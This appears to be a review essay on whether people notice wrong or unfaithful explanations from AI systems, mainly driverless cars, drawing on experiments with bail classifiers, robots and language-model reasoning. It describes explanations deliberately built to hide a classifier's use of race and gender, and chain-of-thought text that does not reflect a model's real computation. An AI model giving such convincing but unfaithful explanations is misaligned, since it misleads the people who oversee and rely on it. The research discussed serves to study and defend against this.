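| No cars (false) | 27 | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The false report of two cars seems to have reassured people as much as the true report did. Only 2 of 16 people braked after hearing it, compared with 3 of 15 who heard the correct number and 8 of 15 who heard nothing. The groups were small, so the difference between those who heard nothing and those who heard the correct number could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06).

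The report of no cars had a very different effect, with 20 of 27 people braking. Andersen and colleagues attribute this to people spotting the mistake, but that seems to be only part of the reason. Of the 18 who noticed the mistake, 16 braked, so the other four who braked were among the nine who didn't notice it. Like the people in the silent car, those four may simply have been alarmed that the car drove into traffic without slowing.

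What people reported noticing therefore did not reliably predict what they did. Five of the seven who noticed that the car had counted two cars instead of five let it continue. One person explained, "I trust the programming more than the voice." In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, by contrast, a mistake in the explanation lowered confidence in the driving. Trusting the programming over the voice could be correct if the car's speech comes from a separate system, but the people in the simulator had no way to know whether it did. Others had stopped listening closely because the car had done so well until then, although it had been driving for less than two minutes.

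At the first junction and the pedestrian crossing, explanations did not significantly change how many people braked. Andersen and colleagues suggest that people could tell what the car was doing because they saw it slow down. Explanations may therefore influence people most when the car's movement doesn't show what it will do next, which is also when a false explanation is most dangerous.

### Why people punish some mistakes and miss others

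The mistakes that Kaufman and colleagues inserted were easy to notice because the road was in full view and almost anyone can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. In other fields, people may lack the knowledge to notice that an explanation is wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified birds with the help of an AI system. Wrong explanations made them less accurate, especially the non-experts. A driver can also be unable to tell that an explanation is wrong if it concerns something out of view, or if it describes the scene correctly but gives a reason that did not affect the car's plan.

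Even a visible mistake takes some effort to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system against the benefit, and that an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier or more worthwhile. At a busy junction, one glance is enough to refute a claim that there are no cars, but refuting a claim that there are two requires counting moving vehicles. This fits the Danish results, in which 67% noticed the error when the system reported no cars and 44% noticed it when the system reported two, although the difference was not significant. In the online experiment, people only had to watch the video and judge the car, so checking took very little effort.

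Having noticed a mistake, a driver must still decide whether to act. If braking would prevent a collision, it is worthwhile when

p · L > c

where p is the probability of a collision, L is the harm it would cause, and c is the cost of braking unnecessarily. If a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the driver should brake whenever p exceeds 1%. A car that has missed three of the five vehicles at a junction would seem to pass that threshold easily. But stopping suddenly among cars that expect it to keep moving could itself cause a crash, which raises c. The five people who noticed the mistake and did nothing may have judged braking to be the greater risk, though those who gave reasons mostly spoke of trusting the machine. Marking down a car in a questionnaire carries no such risk, which may be one reason why mistakes had such consistent effects on ratings.

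People's reactions may depend more on how obvious a mistake is than on how dangerous it is. Users lost much of their confidence in a car that called a pedestrian a cyclist, even though it braked correctly, but almost nobody intervened when a car overlooked three other cars. In experiments with automated aids for finding targets, when an aid missed targets that people found easy, they also rejected more of its advice on difficult ones, where they needed it most, and performed worse overall.

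*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a study of image recognition, found that people lost more trust after an automation failure if the final result was bad. Every ride ended safely in both experiments that measured ratings, so a wrong explanation just before a near miss might lower ratings further. But after months of harmless mistakes, a driver could learn to ignore the explanations.

Warning people in advance about a system's limitations might help them react more sensibly to its errors. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites earlier research which found that small errors lower trust even when they don't affect overall performance, but that trust holds up much better when people already know the system's limitations. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the explanation and the driving, so that passengers know the car can still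 drive well when its explanation is wrong. They add that separate indicators could mislead passengers if the two systems are connected. In a car like Uber's, whose wrong labels led to wrong predictions, such an indicator would have encouraged the operator to ignore a useful warning.

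## Can people tell a faithful explanation from a merely convincing one?

A passenger who hears that a pedestrian is crossing can look up and check, but can't tell by looking whether the car is slowing for the pedestrian or only because its speed was already falling. The difference becomes visible only when the car approaches a crossing at a steady speed.

Suppose the car has already begun to slow on nine approaches in ten, perhaps for a bend or a queue. The chance that a passenger sees ten crossings without one that reveals the difference is

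0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

To test whether people can tell the difference without such a crossing, researchers would have to vary the real cause of an action while keeping the explanation equally convincing. There seems to be no such published experiment with cars, robots or drones. The closest evidence comes from studies of a bail classifier, a robot that opens medicine bottles, and models that answer questions.

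### A convincing account of a biased classifier

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) set out to mislead people. They asked 47 law students which facts a program should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and favored earlier jail terms and missed court dates most. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the other two.

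They also generated three explanations of the classifier, each a short list of if-then rules that imitated its predictions. Forty-one of the students saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender in the rules | Jail terms and missed court dates in the rules | Agreement with the classifier | Students who would trust it |
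|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the gap between 70% and 88% could be chance, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is much too large for that. The instructions warned everyone that the explanations were correlational, not causal, but the warning evidently did little to protect them.

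The misleading rules could imitate the classifier because other facts about a defendant reveal much of the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can even match every prediction while naming the wrong feature, if the two features always occur together. The same argument applies at the crossing. Let s = 1 when the car's speed has been falling and p = 1 when a pedestrian is present. The car brakes when s = 1, but its explanation is that it brakes when p = 1. The explanation then predicts the car's behaviour correctly in a share of cases equal to

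P(p = s)

If pedestrians and falling speed coincide in 98% of the recordings, the explanation scores 98%, although pedestrians have no effect on the car.

The students' answers were sensible, since nothing in the second or third explanation could have revealed that the classifier used race. Another six students could explore different explanations, for example by asking how the classifier treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the classifier. Six people are very few, but the result suggests that people need a way to ask about the cause they suspect. The bail tool worked out its answers from the classifier's predictions, but if a passenger asked the car whether it would have braked without the pedestrian, the driving model would just generate another sentence.

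### A robot that displayed its own workings

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, studied a robot that learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps. Its planner used an action grammar, which is a set of rules about which actions can follow which, learned from human demonstrations. Another part of its software predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. The robot combined the two.

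The researchers showed 150 people, in five groups, videos of the robot succeeding once and failing once. One group saw only the videos. The other groups also saw either the planner's steps as they happened, a live display of the gripper forces, both displays together, or a written summary at the end. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot to open a bottle. They then watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted the robot's next action from eight options.

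| Compared with the group that saw only the videos | Trust | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's steps | Higher | Better |
| Gripper forces | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Both displays | Higher | Better |
| Written summary | No clear difference | Better |

With 30 people per group, the published test statistics imply that seeing both displays raised trust by about 0.6 standard deviations and prediction accuracy by about 0.8. The written summary helped people predict what the robot would do but didn't clearly raise their trust, so trust ratings alone would not have shown its benefit. The summary may have been weak because it came only after the robot had finished.

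Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the part of a system that increases trust the most need not be the part that contributes most to performance. Their evidence comes mainly from the hardest bottle, whose cap the robot had to pinch. On that bottle, the force model outperformed the planner, yet the force display did little to increase trust. Over all five bottles, the force model and the planner worked about equally well on their own.

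Both live displays came from software that the robot used, so this experiment contained no unfaithful explanation for people to detect. But the planner's steps were an incomplete explanation, and people who saw only those steps did not show clearly less trust in the robot than people who saw both displays. A company that chose explanations by their effect on trust could therefore leave out the forces, even for a bottle where the forces mattered most.

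### Reading causes from text

A more direct test is to ask people which part of a text influenced what came next. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) did this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using the reasoning that two language models wrote while solving school maths problems. To establish the correct answers, they removed one sentence from a model's reasoning, kept the others, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, the removed sentence counted as a cause. They switched off random sampling so that chance could not explain the change.

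Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about which of four earlier sentences had caused a later one. They also saw how the later sentence would begin without the cause. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Taking longer did not help. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right 40% of the time.

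In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that caused it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The natural guess is a different earlier sentence, which states the same distance, but the model could do without that sentence because the problem also gives the distance. People probably look for the sentence that would justify the later one, while the model may depend on something else.

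That example also shows a limit of the test. Removing the filler changed what the model wrote next, but it may not have changed the final answer. The results show that people are poor at seeing how one sentence leads to another, which is slightly different from misjudging what determined the final answer.

An explanation's wording may contain few clues to whether it is faithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares maths solutions that seven language models worked out themselves with justifications they wrote after being given the correct answer. Surface features of the text barely distinguished the two kinds in five of the models, although classifiers that read the models' internal activations distinguished them in all seven. People might notice something that those surface features don't measure. Pairs like these come close to what an experiment on people would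 need, because both texts end in the same correct answer but only one describes how the model got there.

### Correct answers and bad reasons

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, paired correct answers with bad reasons in logic puzzles. In one puzzle, the advice was to discard the word "flowers", which was correct because the remaining words were names of flowers, but the explanation given was that they were colours. For 19 puzzles, 22 students saw advice that appeared to come from ChatGPT but was written by the researchers. The advice was correct on 13 puzzles, and six of those had a misleading explanation.

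Participants did significantly worse when correct advice came with a misleading explanation than with a good one, but their confidence was not significantly lower. Cabitza and colleagues infer that people didn't realise the explanations were misleading. The lower accuracy casts doubt on this, since anyone who accepted the advice would have been right. Perhaps the explanations confused people without making them suspicious. The two sets of puzzles may also have differed in difficulty, and 22 people are too few to rule out a drop in confidence. Kaufman and colleagues cite the study as evidence that non-experts tend to miss wrong explanations, but these participants were taking a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

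*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) used real image-reading models whose explanations could not be faithful about colour, because the models received black-and-white pictures. The 160 participants saw the same pictures in colour. One model answered that the season was autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had no colour information and presumably guessed green because trees usually are.

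Half the participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. For the black-and-white pictures, the explanations raised ratings of the models' ability to recognise colours by 0.24 to 0.63 points on a five-point scale, although they should have lowered those ratings or left them unchanged. Ratings of every other ability rose too, but all the ratings stayed low because the answers were wrong. Sieker and colleagues had deliberately excluded pictures that a model got right without colour. Those cases would have been the most interesting here, because a correct answer that comes with a reference to a colour the model never received is much like the sentence about a pedestrian from the car that follows its own speed.

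In the largest of these experiments, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation, a model's moral verdict and its reasoning. They had left some of the reasoning intact and damaged the rest. Participants flagged an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound texts. Measured by d′, their ability to distinguish damaged from sound reasoning was

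z(0.69) − z(0.155) ≈ 1.5

for contradictions, but only about 0.75 for missing steps. Confident wording reduced detection further, from 47% to 40.5% on average, without changing how much people trusted the model.

An unfaithful explanation often leaves something out too, such as the falling speed. That omission should be even harder to detect than the missing steps in this experiment, because the argument from "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk" to "I will slow down" is complete without it. People who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning, while those who noticed one gave 1.99. Some of that difference may arise because people who already distrust a model probably read its reasoning more critically and so notice more errors.

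### A score beside the explanation

If people can't judge an explanation unaided, a second model could check it for them. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tested this with people who could not see the picture, as a blind passenger could not see the road. Participants read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and judged whether the answer was correct. Some also saw a quality score,

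score = (v / n) · (P₀ / Σ Pⱼ)

n is the number of visual details in the explanation, and v is the number that a second model confirmed in the picture. P₀ is the probability that the explanation supports the given answer, and the sum adds the corresponding probabilities for all possible answers. In one example, a model wrongly answered that a photo showed noon. The second model confirmed half the details in the explanation, which also supported "afternoon" quite well, so the score was 0.50 · 0.57 ≈ 0.29.

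On one set of questions, the score raised the accuracy of people's judgements by 11.1 percentage points. People believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often and rejected correct ones 5.3 points less often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. A random score did not help in the same way. These figures exclude cases where people said they were unsure.

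He and colleagues call the first half of the score "visual fidelity", but it measures grounding. The second half measures how well the explanation singles out the answer. Neither half measures whether the explanation reflects the computation behind the answer. The pedestrian sentence, for example, is true and clearly favours slowing down over keeping speed, so it would score close to 1 whether the car was braking for the pedestrian or following its own speed. In most of the tests, the models gave the answer before the explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can rely on a system more wisely without faithful explanations.

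### Who needs the real cause?

True and useful statements may be enough for a passenger in a driverless taxi, who can't brake. Kaufman and colleagues argue that developers should release explanations only if they are confident the explanations are accurate.

But the word "because" adds a claim about the cause of the car's action to the description of the scene. Cabitza and colleagues describe an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no real information produced about as much trust as genuine ones. A company could avoid the problem by having its cars announce "pedestrian ahead, slowing down", which tells a passenger nearly as much as the longer sentence with "because" but makes no claim about the cause.

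A driver supervising the car has more at stake, because the driver uses earlier explanations to decide how closely to watch the car later. *Don't Be Fooled* (2025) reports an experiment with 160 people in which incorrect explanations left them with flawed reasoning strategies after they had worked with an AI system. If a driver learns from an explanation that the car brakes for pedestrians when it is actually responding to its own speed, the driver will watch the wrong crossings. For this driver, that explanation is worse than none, even though its description of the road is accurate.

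Engineers need to know the real cause of a failure to fix it. Suppose a car hits someone after approaching at a steady speed, and its earlier explanations all mentioned pedestrians. An engineer might collect more pictures of pedestrians when the fault lies in how the model uses its motion record. A crash investigator could misidentify the cause in the same way. An official deciding whether to allow the car on the road is in the same position as the law students, who were willing to deploy a classifier they would have rejected if they had seen its rules.

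These professionals can check the explanation instead of trusting it, though. Ding and colleagues, for example, intend the results of their image-editing test to be useful to regulators. Engineers can run such tests on a driving model, and an investigator can too if the company has kept the sensor data and the exact model version.

The supervising driver is in the worst position of all these people, because they need to know what the car will do at the next crossing but can't run the test. A better-worded explanation can't solve this. The driver would learn more from a plain warning, based on engineers' tests, that the car might not brake for pedestrians when it approaches at a steady speed.
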